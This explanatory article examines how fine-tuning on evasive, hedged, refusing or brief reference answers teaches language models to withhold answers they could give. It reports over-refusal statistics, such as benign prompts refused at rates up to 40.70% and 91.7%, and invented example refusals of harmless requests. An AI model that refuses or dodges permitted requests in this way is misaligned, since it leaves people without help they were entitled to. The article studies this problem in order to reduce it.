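# How imitating low-quality reference answers teaches models evasive or shallow behavior

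## What does a model learn when it is trained to copy answers?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. For any stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of writing, much of it from the web, to produce a base model. A base model holds a great deal of information, but it continues text instead of replying to it. For example, it may continue the prompt "What is the capital of France?" with further quiz questions about Germany and Italy (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

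The usual first step in turning a base model into an assistant is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts, pair each one with an example answer, called a reference answer or demonstration, and adjust the model until it tends to produce those answers. If the reference answers dodge the question, hedge without reason, refuse harmless requests or stop before the answer is complete, the model can learn to do the same, even when it could have given a better answer.

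### From base model to assistant

Most assistants go through at least one further stage of training. In preference tuning, developers train the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt so that it favors the better one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common method. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

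The mix of training stages has shifted over the years, as Lambert describes. OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose 2022 recipe became standard, started with roughly 10,000 reference answers, mainly by human writers, followed by human comparisons on 33,000 prompts and RL on 31,000. Tülu 3, an open model that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, used about a million reference answers, most of them from other models such as GPT-4o, before preference tuning and a small RL stage. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model around a large RL stage. It then sampled answers from the resulting model, kept the good ones and ran SFT on about 800,000 examples.

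Paid writers were the original source of reference answers but are no longer the main one. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, mentions a cheaper method, which is to take an existing dataset for a language task and put an instruction in front of each item. Volunteers have also written reference answers, and developers have taken others from question-and-answer forums. According to Lambert, model-written answers have largely replaced human ones at this stage of training, except for the hardest reasoning problems, because strong models now write better answers than most people can at that scale. The flaws in a current dataset may well be habits copied from another model.

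### What the loss measures

Training lowers a number called the loss. Let $x$ be the prompt, $y_1, \dots, y_T$ the tokens of the reference answer, and $\pi_\theta$ the probabilities that come out of a model with adjustable parameters $\theta$. For one example the SFT loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The training loss is computed by taking the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives each answer token, given the prompt and the answer so far, and adding up the results. Developers normally leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so the model learns from the answers alone.

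Suppose the prompt is "How do I get rid of the mice in my kitchen without poison?" and the reference answer is "Use traps". For simplicity, we count this answer as three tokens: "Use", "traps" and the marker that ends the answer. Before training, the model gives them probabilities of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.05, so the loss is 1.61 + 0.69 + 3.00 = 5.30. More than half of the loss comes from the end marker, because the model gave a probability of 0.70 to continuing with "along", as in "along the walls". The loss can get close to zero only if the model learns to stop after "Use traps".

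Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, calculate how the loss changes with each candidate token's raw score. This slope equals the token's current probability minus its target. In SFT, the target is 1 for the reference token and 0 for every other token, so the slope is 0.05 − 1 = −0.95 for the end marker and 0.70 − 0 = 0.70 for "along". Training moves each score against its slope, which raises the score of the end marker and lowers the scores of the alternatives. The score of "along" falls the most because it was the most likely continuation.

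The formula stays the same when the reference answer is full and useful, though it may then favor a different word, such as "along". It has no term for whether an answer is correct, complete or useful to the person who asked. Chaudhari and colleagues note that SFT has a model imitate examples of good summaries without defining what makes a summary good or giving examples of what to avoid.

The same holds over a whole dataset. The average loss is the sum of the entropy of the reference answers, which measures their variety and which the model cannot change, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the data. The divergence is zero only when the two match. So if three in ten reference answers to questions like this one are refusals, a model that fits the data perfectly refuses three times in ten, however well it could have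 answered. Likewise, a model trained on answers less detailed than its own learns to give less detail.

A falling loss therefore shows little except that the model is getting better at matching the reference answers. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), Verma reports an SFT run in which the loss fell from 1.286 to 0.307 over 313 steps, while the model's accuracy at predicting the next reference token rose from 75.4% to 93.3%. A dataset of uniformly evasive answers could produce figures just as good, or better, since stock phrases are easy to predict. Verma also fine-tuned a model on thousands of records of people who saw thin search results and searched again with a better query. Given a real question, the model ran one search, got mediocre results and answered anyway. This is an anecdote without a control, but it fits the formula, because the records contained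 the second search but not the reason for it.

One could try to build the missing judgment into the loss. Xie and colleagues review methods that weight each reference token, often by the model's own current probability for it, so that unlikely tokens count for less. But a token can be unlikely because it is noise or because it contains something the model has yet to learn, and these methods give it the same weight in both cases. Their own method uses a second model as a teacher, and it beat the alternatives in all ten combinations of model and reasoning dataset they tried. The teacher adds information from outside the reference answer, which is probably necessary to distinguish the two cases.

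### Four poor answers to one question

Even a model that has everything it needs to answer the mouse question can fail the person asking. The replies below are invented.

| Kind of answer | Definition | Reply to the mouse question |
|---|---|---|
| Evasive answer | Avoids the question although a useful and acceptable answer exists | "Mice are a very common problem, and every household handles them differently." |
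| Unwarranted hedge | Weakens a claim about which the model is not in fact unsure | "I may be wrong, but snap traps could possibly help in some cases." |
| Unwarranted refusal | Declines a harmless request as if it were harmful | "I can't help with harming animals." |
| Shallow answer | Addresses the question but leaves out substance the model could have supplied | "Use traps." |
| Good answer | | "Set several snap traps against the walls, bait them with peanut butter and check them daily. Plug any gap a pencil would fit through with steel wool, and keep food in sealed containers, or new mice will move in." |

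Saying "I don't know" is abstention. It is the right reply when a model lacks the knowledge, but when the model has it, the reply is evasive, and this is the easiest kind of evasive answer to count. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) distinguishes abstention for lack of knowledge from refusal under a safety policy. The distinction matters because the same words, such as "I'm not able to answer that", can express either one.

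### How researchers count them

To measure unwarranted refusals, also called false refusals or over-refusals, researchers send a model harmless prompts and count the share it turns down. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Hasan and Biswas, 2026) did this for 21 models with public weights, using harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones. The models refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of them. Llama-3-8B, for instance, declined to help with a website for "debatable content, with a focus on freedom of speech". Searching for phrases such as "I cannot" misses partial or roundabout refusals, so the paper used model judges, which are language models that grade or label answers. Two judges from different model families gave very similar over-refusal rates.

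Measured refusal rates depend heavily on the prompts used. In its 2026 safety report on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic describes very low over-refusal in areas such as user wellbeing and bias. *RefusalBench* (2026) tests models on biological research and counts both direct and indirect refusals. On that benchmark, another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, refused 91.7% of the time when given a dozen benign prompts five times each. Some refusals come from separate classifiers rather than from the model's training. Anthropic's report on Fable 5.1 describes such classifiers, which are programs that screen requests, and they also block some benign ones.

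*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly measures abstention with an over-abstention rate, the fraction of answerable questions on which a model abstains. *Alignment for Honesty*, by Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), uses a version better suited to studying imitation, because it compares a model before and after fine-tuning. It is the share of questions the model answered correctly before fine-tuning that now get "I don't know". If there were 100 such questions, and the model now gets 80 right and 5 wrong and abstains on 15, the score is 0.15. The paper's detector looks for phrases like "I'm not familiar with", and it occasionally flags a reply that also contains the correct answer.

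The test's format can inflate these numbers. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), adding an "Unknown" option to one logic test lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy from 78.4% to 53.0%, and the model chose that option on 42.4% of the items. On a set of science questions, it chose "Unknown" 0.2% of the time. Comparing a model before and after training with identical wording avoids some of this inflation.

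Hedges are harder, since the same words can be warranted in one model and unwarranted in another. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, had human raters mark factual answers from five models as hedged, qualified or assertive, without having asked the models to state their confidence. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones. It is tempting to call the 11.1% unwarranted, but a lucky guess is correct too. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) gets closer to the definition. It estimates confidence by sampling many answers to the same prompt and checking how often they do not contradict a given claim, then compares that figure with how decisively the answer words the claim. If 19 of 20 samples are consistent with the claim that snap traps work, "could possibly help in some cases" is an unwarranted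 hedge. (The samples could all be wrong, of course. This measures whether the wording fits the model's confidence, not whether the claim is true.)

No measure of shallowness is as direct as these. The usual substitute is word count, which is crude. Sadi and colleagues found that answers to medical questions were about 45% longer when the asker claimed any identity, whether patient, physician or researcher.

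Otherwise researchers fall back on general scores, which can change even when none of the four behaviors does. People rate answers on a scale or choose between two of them. Chaudhari and colleagues note that raters often disagree, and that a preference alone gives little information about the reason for it. Model judges are much cheaper. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgments have high noise and low bias, while model judgments have low noise and high bias. For example, model judges tend to prefer their own writing. Preference data in general is also known to favor verbose answers.

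### Why "low quality" is too coarse

Reference answers also have defects, which don't correspond exactly to the behaviors in the table. For the mouse question, "Mice can't climb, so keep your food on a shelf" is wrong. "Use traps" is too short. "lol same, peanut butter on a snap trap by the wall, then stuff the holes w steel wool" is informal but contains most of the good answer. A paragraph on how mice came to live alongside people is off topic. "Consult a licensed pest-control professional before setting any trap" is needlessly cautious.

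There is no reason to expect different kinds of low-quality answers to do the same damage. Training on many copies of a wrong answer about mice might teach the model a false belief without making it less forthcoming. Informal answers might change the model's manner without harming the user. Only short, off-topic and overcautious answers are obvious candidates for teaching evasion or shallowness, and even for those, an experiment has to establish the link.

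Whether a reference answer is needlessly cautious can depend on the model being trained. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* observes that what is outside one model's ability may be within another's. A reference answer of "I don't know" to a question about an obscure battle is a sound lesson for a model that lacks the fact, but it teaches evasion to a model that has it, so nobody can find this defect by reading the dataset alone. To deal with this, Yang and colleagues first sample several answers to each question from the model they are about to train, and sort the questions by how often it gets them right.

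Suppose researchers drop the worst-rated half of a dataset, retrain, and find that a model judge scores the new model higher. If the discarded answers were mostly short, the new model probably writes more, and the judge may just score longer answers higher. If many of them were wrong, the higher score could reflect better accuracy. The new model may also refuse less, but researchers can't tell without running the same harmless prompts on both models. To show that evasive reference answers cause evasive behavior, they have to vary how evasive those reference answers are, hold length, tone and correctness as steady as possible, and count the trained model's evasive replies.

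## Why did chatbots trained on human conversation keep saying "I don't know"?

The best-documented early case of learned evasion comes from the chatbots of about 2015 to 2022. In *A Neural Conversational Model*, Vinyals and Le (2015) took a type of network built for machine translation and trained it to produce the next line of a conversation from the lines before it. The loss was the same as in SFT, with the conversation so far as the prompt and the next line as the reference answer. They did not start from a pretrained base model, so the network learned only from those conversations.

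One version of the chatbot learned from the chat logs of an IT helpdesk. It could ask users for their operating system and error message, and sometimes talk them through a fix. Another version learned from 62 million sentences of film subtitles. Asked about the purpose of emotions, it replied "i don't know". It had also picked up the habit of hedging, whether its answer was right or wrong. When asked how many legs a cat has, it said "four, i think", and for a spider it said "three, i think".

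In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) found that 0.45% of sentences in their subtitle data contained "I don't know". Yet four stock replies, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of their chatbot's replies.

### One reply for every prompt

Film subtitles are poor material for learning conversation. Lison and Bibauw (2017) point out in *Not All Dialogues are Created Equal* that subtitles often don't mark who is speaking, so the "reply" in a training pair may be the same character still talking. Many lines mention characters the chatbot has no information about, and a substantial portion are fillers such as "Perhaps" and "Err".

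Even with cleaner data, chatbots would have faced a deeper problem, because conversation rarely has one right reply. Each of the thousands of good answers to "What did you do today?" is rare, while "I don't know" appears often because it fits thousands of different prompts.

Wei, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Neural Dialog Systems Generate Short and Meaningless Replies?*, tested whether unpredictable references are enough to make a model bland. Their English-to-German translation model produced output 98.9% as long as the human translations, while a chatbot with the same design wrote replies only 81.3% as long as the human ones. They then shuffled the German sentences in the translation training data, so that each was still a good translation, but of a different English sentence. After training on fully shuffled pairs, the translation model's output was only 74.0% as long as the references,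 and its vocabulary was much less varied.

The effect was weaker with partial shuffling. When three-quarters of the pairs were wrong, the output was still 92.6% as long as the references. A shuffled pair is also a mistake, whereas a chatbot's training data contain many different acceptable replies. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that a model can learn to be bland from sentences that are good in themselves.

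### The most probable reply

Suppose 10% of the reference replies to "What are you doing?" are "I don't know", and the other 90% are split evenly among 30 informative replies, such as "Fixing the sink", at 3% each. A model that fits these data perfectly is nine times as likely to give an informative reply as to say "I don't know". But "I don't know" is the most probable single reply, at 10% against 3% for each of the others.

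How often the same model replies "I don't know" depends on decoding, the procedure that turns the model's probabilities into a reply. If the program always picks the most probable reply, the user gets "I don't know" every time. If it samples, drawing a reply at random in proportion to the probabilities, the user gets "I don't know" 10% of the time.

The more ways there are to answer a message, the smaller the share of replies a stock reply needs to be the most common one. With 30 equally common informative replies, "I don't know" is the most common once it makes up more than 1 in 31 replies, or 3.2%. With 1,000 informative replies, 0.1% is enough.

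Early chatbots mostly tried to find the most probable reply. Checking every possible reply would have taken far too long, so developers used shortcuts. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, while beam search keeps many partial replies going and returns the best complete one. Greedy decoding can miss the stock reply by accident. If 12 of the 30 informative replies begin with "I'm", it starts with "I'm" and never gets to "I don't know". A more thorough search therefore tends to produce duller replies. *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation* (He and Glass, 2019) found that beam search gave far less varied replies than greedy decoding, and that they were usually only one token long.

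"I don't know" gains a larger advantage when a model can't tell prompts apart. For example, a model might treat "What are you doing?" and nine other questions as the same prompt. If each question has its own 30 equally likely informative replies, and "I don't know" makes up the other 10% of its replies, then the probability of each informative reply falls from 3% to 0.3%, while "I don't know" stays at 10%. *Why Do Neural Response Generation Models Prefer Universal Replies?* (2018) gives a formal argument for why this kind of training favors replies that fit any prompt.

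### Penalizing replies that fit everything

Li and colleagues left the training alone and changed how the program chose among replies. Let $x$ be the prompt and $y$ a possible reply. Instead of the reply with the highest $p(y \mid x)$, their program looked for

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \left\{ \log p(y \mid x) - \lambda \log p(y) \right\}$$

Here $p(y)$ is the probability of the reply regardless of the prompt, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily to penalize replies that are common across prompts. When $\lambda$ is 1, the expression measures how much more probable the prompt makes the reply. This is the mutual information between the two, which gives the method its name, maximum mutual information.

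In the example above, suppose that "I don't know" makes up 5% of all replies in the data and "Fixing the sink" 0.05%. With $\lambda = 0.5$, "I don't know" scores −2.30 + 1.50 = −0.80, and "Fixing the sink" scores −3.51 + 3.80 = 0.29. The informative reply scores higher, as it would for any $\lambda$ above about 0.26.

In practice the penalty also hit ordinary grammatical phrasing, which is common everywhere too, so Li and colleagues applied it only to the first few words. They also tried a second version, which is equivalent in theory:

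$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \left\{ (1-\lambda) \log p(y \mid x) + \lambda \log p(x \mid y) \right\}$$

The new term comes from a separate model that predicts the prompt from the reply. "What are you doing?" is easier to predict from "Fixing the sink" than from "I don't know." This model needs a complete reply, so the program first made a long list of candidates by beam search and then re-ranked them, which can't help much if they are all bland.

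On subtitles, the first version more than tripled the proportion of distinct words in the output. On Twitter conversations, the second version raised BLEU, a measure of word overlap with human replies, from 4.31 to 5.22. Human judges who compared replies to 1,000 Twitter prompts preferred its replies to the ordinary chatbot's by a small but statistically significant margin. But the judges had instructions to prefer the more specific reply, so the comparison partly tested whether the method did what it was designed to do.

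The better replies had been in the model all along. For "How old are you?", the original ranking already contained "Twenty-five", but below "I don't know" and "I'm fine". After re-ranking, the top reply was "Twenty-eight". (The chatbot had no age, of course. A more specific reply is not necessarily a more truthful one.)

### Changing the data or the training

One could also remove the stock replies before training. Csaky, Purgai and Recski (2019), in *Improving Neural Conversational Models with Entropy-Based Data Filtering*, did this automatically by measuring how many different prompts each reply follows. The entropy of a reply $y$ is

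$$H(y) = -\sum_i p(x_i \mid y) \log_2 p(x_i \mid y)$$

where $p(x_i \mid y)$ is the fraction of the reply's appearances that come after prompt $x_i$. A reply that always follows the same prompt has an entropy of 0, and one that follows eight different prompts once each has an entropy of 3. The same formula with prompts and replies swapped finds open-ended prompts such as "What did you do today?".

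Csaky and colleagues filtered DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations, by dropping every pair whose reply had an entropy above 1, which removed 6.98% of the data. The retrained chatbot did better on 16 of 17 automatic metrics, and its average reply grew from 8.6 to 10.9 words, compared with 14.1 for humans. Filtering out open-ended prompts helped less. The gains were smaller on film and Twitter dialogue.

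The study included no human evaluation, and some of its metrics are easy to score well on. Human replies picked at random scored about as well as the actual replies to each prompt on the metrics computed from the reply alone.

He and Glass trained chatbots directly against repeating the same replies. They had a trained chatbot answer the training prompts and tracked how often it gave each exact reply. Whenever a reply exceeded a set share of the replies, one training step lowered its probability, and another step of ordinary training on the human reply kept the model from deteriorating. The table shows the most frequent reply's share of all replies. The chatbots used greedy decoding.

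| | Ubuntu support chats | Switchboard phone calls | Film subtitles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human replies | 1.1% | 10.0% | 0.47% |
| Ordinary chatbot | 4.4% | 37.4% | 20% |
| With mutual information | 4.5% | 23% | 3.6% |
| With negative training, looser limit | 1.2% | 12.4% | 3.1% |
| With negative training, stricter limit | 1.3% | 9.8% | 0.6% |

Negative training brought the chatbots close to the human figures, but it also made them ramble. The marker that ends a reply appears in every penalized example, so the model learned to avoid it. He and Glass had to cut the penalty on that marker to a tenth. Human raters then preferred the new replies on all three datasets, most clearly for the phone calls, where they chose the new reply 36.4% of the time, chose the old one 18.3% of the time, and called the rest ties.

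Less repetition did not always mean a better answer. The original chatbot answered the remark "now these are long haired" with "i do n't know", and the retrained one answered it with "i 've been in a very very good shape".

Li, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Diversifying Neural Dialogue Generation via Negative Distillation*, found that negative training on DailyDialog tended to produce a short generic sentence followed by nonsense. They instead trained a deliberately generic chatbot on the half of the data with the highest reply entropy, then trained a second chatbot to differ from it. Three raters compared 50 of the second chatbot's replies with those of an ordinary chatbot and judged the second chatbot's more informative 77.3% of the time. Yet in one published example, the ordinary chatbot's generic reply is plainly more useful. When the user complains that a phone turns itself off, the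 ordinary chatbot asks "What's the problem?", while the second chatbot replies "I am calling to tell you that he is in the right desk."

### Data, training or decoding?

All these remedies made replies more varied, but that alone doesn't show what had gone wrong. *Adversarial Bootstrapping for Dialogue Model Training* (Olabiyi, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) attributes the problem to the stock replies in the data, the training objective and a mismatch called exposure bias. During training, the model predicts each word from the earlier words of a human's reply, but in use it continues from its own words, so errors can build up.

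*Measuring the 'I don't know' Problem through the Lens of Gricean Quantity* (Khayrallah and Sedoc, 2020) compares the score a model gives to "I don't know" with the score it gives to the human reference reply for each prompt. The score is the average log-probability per token, so short replies don't score higher merely because they are short. The paper's measure, Relative Utterance Quantity, is the percentage of prompts for which the reference scores higher. The chatbot doesn't generate any text in this test, so neither decoding nor exposure bias can affect the result.

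They ran it on chatbots trained on DailyDialog, with and without entropy filtering of the replies. They also searched for better hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training.

| Chatbot | Reference scores higher, training prompts | Reference scores higher, new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.5% | 12.2% |
| Filtered data | 37.9% | 15.5% |
| Tuned settings | 95.3% | 35.7% |
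| Filtered data and tuned settings | 89.2% | 30.7% |

With reasonable default settings, 71.5% of the time "I don't know" scored higher than the reply the model had trained on. Tuning reduced this to 4.7%, a much larger improvement than filtering achieved. Taken alone, these results could suggest that the problem was mostly caused by the training settings rather than the data.

Even after tuning, "I don't know" outscored the human reply on 64.3% of new prompts. Tuning had also reduced dropout from 0.4 to zero. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training to discourage memorization, so the tuned model had probably memorized many of its training pairs. Human raters scored its replies 2.7 out of 5 for interestingness, up from 2.6 before tuning, and chose the tuned and untuned chatbots almost equally often in direct comparisons.

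A low score on this test also doesn't prove that the training was bad. In the example with 30 informative replies, a model that fits the data perfectly gives "I don't know" a higher probability than any informative reply. If all the replies are equally long, the model fails the test on every informative one. Khayrallah and Sedoc argue that a model should have learned the data it trained on, but to pass here it would have to memorize which reply went with which copy of the prompt.

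The length of training did matter. Csaky and colleagues also trained their unfiltered chatbot well past the point where its loss on held-out conversations was lowest. Its average reply grew from 8.6 to 11.5 words, a bigger gain than filtering had produced. They acknowledge that part of this gain may again be memorization.

Decoding was probably the main reason chatbots repeated common replies so much more often than people did, at least on subtitles. The most frequent human reply there made up 0.47% of replies, and greedy decoding raised that share to 20%. Choosing replies by mutual information lowered it to 3.6% without changing the data or the trained chatbot. On the Ubuntu chats, though, He and Glass couldn't find any setting at which mutual information helped, so the importance of decoding must vary between datasets. The stock replies originally came from the data, and no decoding method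 can make up for a model that hasn't learned what a good reply would be.

### What carries over to large pretrained models

The most probable reply can be a bad one however large the model is. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) imagine a scientific paper with $2^{100}$ equally good abstracts. If one training example in a trillion is instead drawn from ten fixed bad outputs, the most probable output of a perfectly trained model is a bad one. Sampling from that model would produce a bad output only once in a trillion tries.

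They then searched for the most probable output of Meta's base model LLaMA-7B and of two assistants, Alpaca and Guanaco, that other developers had fine-tuned from it. The most probable output was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts with the base model, 16% with Alpaca, and 7.7% with Guanaco, whose fine-tuning data always contained full answers. For another 46 prompts, Alpaca's most probable output was a placeholder meaning "no output", presumably left over from its training data. For both assistants, the prompts with empty outputs were generally open-ended.

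Users of current assistants rarely run into this problem because assistants now usually generate text by sampling. Google's Meena chatbot, described in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), already sampled several candidate replies. Raters judged whether its replies made sense and whether they were specific. The specificity rating was useful because "I don't know" makes sense after almost anything.

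Sampling offers only partial protection, because developers often lower the sampling temperature, which shifts probability toward already likely options. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and then rescales the results to add up to 1. If we apply this to whole replies for simplicity, the probability of "I don't know" in the 30-reply example rises from 10% to 27%.

The risk also depends on how many good replies a question allows. "What is the capital of France?" has one right answer and few natural ways to word it, so a stock evasion would have to make up a large share of the reference answers to become the most probable reply. The question about mice in the kitchen has countless good answers, so a deflection could well become the most probable reply if even a few percent of the reference answers to such questions used it word for word.

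Early chatbots trained from scratch on subtitles learned few facts, so when one answered a factual question with "I don't know", the reply was often accurate. A pretrained model has learned many more, and may give the same reply even when it could produce the answer.

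## How does a model learn to hedge or say "I don't know" when it knows the answer?

The writer of a reference answer may know more or less than the model that learns to copy it. In April 2023 John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a talk at UC Berkeley that this mismatch leads models to make things up. The same argument explains how a model can learn to withhold an answer it has. (A model "knows" an answer, for this purpose, if it usually gives it when asked several times.)

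### When the writer and the model know different things

The Decoder, a technology news site, reported two examples from Schulman. In the first, a fine-tuning dataset pairs a question about the genre of Star Wars with the reference answer "Sci-Fi". The base model already has this fact from pretraining, so it learns only to answer questions with facts it has. The second example asks for the title of the Han Solo spin-off film, and the reference answer is "Solo". If the film never came up in pretraining, the model learns to produce a title without having that fact.

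In the reverse case, the model knows the answer, but the writer doesn't and says so. Goldberg's *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023) restated Schulman's argument at length and applied it to models trained on other models' output. Such a model may learn to abstain on questions it could answer, because the model it copies couldn't answer them. This matters more now than in 2023, since models now write most reference answers.

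Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, had made both halves of the argument in December 2021. In *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, he imagines a model that can do sums in its head or accept a small penalty to use a calculator. If it learns by copying people who are worse than it is at mental arithmetic, it will use the calculator too often, and if they are better, it will use it too rarely. Gao thought a model that knows more than the people it copies was less dangerous than one that knows less, though developers might underestimate it. The same model can have both problems in different subjects.

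One reader of Goldberg's essay objected that if fine-tuning updates all of a model's weights, it might teach the model the missing fact. Another pointed out that in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, the models trained only on reference answers hallucinated less than both the base models and the models further trained with RL. That result is limited evidence against Goldberg's argument, which is about questions the model has to answer from memory, because it came from tasks such as summarization, where the facts should come from a text the user supplies. But the commenter was right that nobody had yet offered much evidence, and asked for some; experiments followed in 2024.

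### The blind guess

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that fine-tuning has different effects on familiar and unfamiliar questions. When a training question is familiar, the base model already associates it with the right answer, and fine-tuning only has to strengthen that association. When the question is unfamiliar, there is little association to strengthen, but the model can still lower its loss by making the answers that are common among unfamiliar examples more probable, whatever the question. They call the result a "blind guess".

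For SFT, we can work out exactly what the best blind guess is. Suppose there are $n$ unfamiliar examples with reference answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$, and the model gives all of them the same probabilities $P$. Let $f(y)$ be the fraction of these examples whose reference answer is $y$. The total loss is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(y_i) = -n\sum_y f(y)\log P(y) = n\left[H(f) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(f \,\|\, P)\right]$$

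These terms are again the entropy and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the loss is lowest when $P = f$. The best blind guess is therefore the distribution of reference answers over the unfamiliar examples.

If a model is trained on ten unfamiliar questions whose reference answers are ten different names, the best it can do is give each name a probability of 0.1, for an average loss of 2.30. If all ten answers are "I don't know", it can get the loss down to zero. If six are "I don't know" and four are different names, it does best by giving "I don't know" a probability of 0.6 and each name 0.1, for an average loss of 1.23. The model will then abstain on 60% of unfamiliar questions with sampling, and on all of them with greedy decoding.

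Real models can at least tell that a "who" question calls for a name and a "when" question calls for a date, so a model trained on true answers will make up an answer of the right type.

The last step in the argument is that the model gives the same guess when it gets an unfamiliar question after training. This requires the model to have some internal signal that separates familiar questions from unfamiliar ones, so that it processes a new unfamiliar question like the unfamiliar ones in its training data. The formula doesn't establish that the model has such a signal, so the last step doesn't follow from the formula alone.

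Kang and colleagues mention in the 2024 version of their paper that networks without pretraining also drift toward a constant prediction on unfamiliar inputs. That constant reflects the whole training set, whereas in a pretrained model it reflects only the unfamiliar examples. A small part of a dataset could therefore determine how a pretrained model handles every hard question.

The first test used the base model Llama 2 7B and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. One copy of the model was trained on questions whose correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. For a second copy, the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly, but the reference answer was B for half of the unfamiliar questions and C for the other half. Both copies favored the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions got less familiar, the first copy's predictions approached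 an even split over all four letters. The second copy's approached an even split between B and C, even when the right answer was A or D, a preference that general confusion wouldn't produce.

### The same number of "I don't know" answers in different places

The experiment most relevant to evasion used TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions with short answers. Before fine-tuning, Kang and colleagues had Llama 2 7B answer each question 12 times and counted a question as unfamiliar if more than six answers were wrong. They then fine-tuned the model on three versions of the dataset, with the same questions and training settings.

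| Reference answers | Trained model on familiar questions | Trained model on unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|
| True answers throughout | Mostly correct | Increasingly wrong |
| "I don't know" on unfamiliar questions only | Mostly correct | Increasingly "I don't know" |
| Equally many "I don't know" answers, placed at random | Abstains about as often as on unfamiliar ones | Abstains about as often as on familiar ones |

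When the "I don't know" answers were placed at random, abstention no longer depended on whether the model could answer the question. If 40% of the reference answers are "I don't know", then 40% of the reference answers to questions the model can answer are too, and a model that fits these data perfectly will respond "I don't know" to 40% of the questions it could answer.

This comes close to the ideal test of whether evasive reference answers cause evasive behavior. Two versions of the data contained the same amount of abstention, so the difference between the models trained on them must come from which questions were answered with an abstention. Kang and colleagues saw the same pattern with another base model, Mistral 7B. But the experiment is narrow. Both base models were small by current standards, each learned a single task, and the answers were a few words long. Kang and colleagues also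 note that many real questions are partly familiar, which their account doesn't cover well.

Real writers probably fall somewhere between the second and third rows of the table. A battle that is obscure to a person is usually obscure to a model too, so writers will tend to say "I don't know" to questions the model can't answer either, though the overlap won't be complete. If a writer abstains on 60% of the questions the model can't answer and 10% of those it can, the model can learn to do the same and lose a tenth of its useful answers.

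The same logic might apply to shallow answers. Kang and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical example about Bridget Driscoll, the first pedestrian killed by a car in Great Britain. Using a full biography of her as the reference answer teaches a model with little knowledge of her to write details it doesn't know, while a one-line answer teaches it to be brief about obscure people. In their biography experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the opening sentences of about 105,000 Wikipedia entries. The model made fewer true claims and more false ones about more obscure people, and on average only 47% of its claims were true. Evidently, a model doesn't shorten an answer just because it lacks the knowledge to continue. The experiment didn't test whether training on brief answers about familiar people would make a model brief about people it knows well.

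### When the model does learn the new fact

The commenter who thought fine-tuning could just teach the missing fact was partly right. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on a dataset in which half the facts were new to it. The model eventually learned the new facts, but substantially more slowly than it learned to reproduce the known ones. That fits the blind-guess account, in which unfamiliar examples give the model little to build on.

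As the model learned the new facts, it also became more prone to hallucinate. Goldberg had expected this kind of memorization to be useless but harmless, and the result suggests he was too optimistic.

More surprisingly, Gekhman and colleagues found that examples of facts the model knows with less certainty are important for teaching it to handle similar questions later. A developer who keeps only the facts a model is surest of may therefore be discarding useful training data, and relabeling the uncertain facts as "I don't know" may be worse.

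Fine-tuning on true reference answers can lower accuracy, even in a model that is already an assistant. In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on 10,000 TriviaQA questions with their true answers. On new TriviaQA questions, the model's share of correct answers fell from 66.8% to 55.0%, and its share of wrong answers rose from 33.2% to 38.1%. The same kind of fine-tuning on MMLU raised accuracy slightly, from 66.8% to 69.5%, perhaps because MMLU is multiple choice and the correct answer is always among the options.

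### Why labels based on the model's own knowledge still go wrong

The obvious remedy is to test the model first and write "I don't know" only for questions it gets wrong. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) did this with the chat version of Llama 2 7B in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* They sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question. If all ten were correct, they used one of them as the reference answer. If any were wrong, they used a stock reply beginning "This question is beyond the scope of my knowledge".

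After training with the best of their methods, the model either answered correctly or rightly abstained on 78.96% of test questions. This is good evidence for the internal signal that the blind-guess account depends on. But SFT on these answers also made the model refuse questions it had been able to answer. Zhu and colleagues report that accuracy fell from 45.05% to 28.57% on TriviaQA and from 24.65% to 15.93% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

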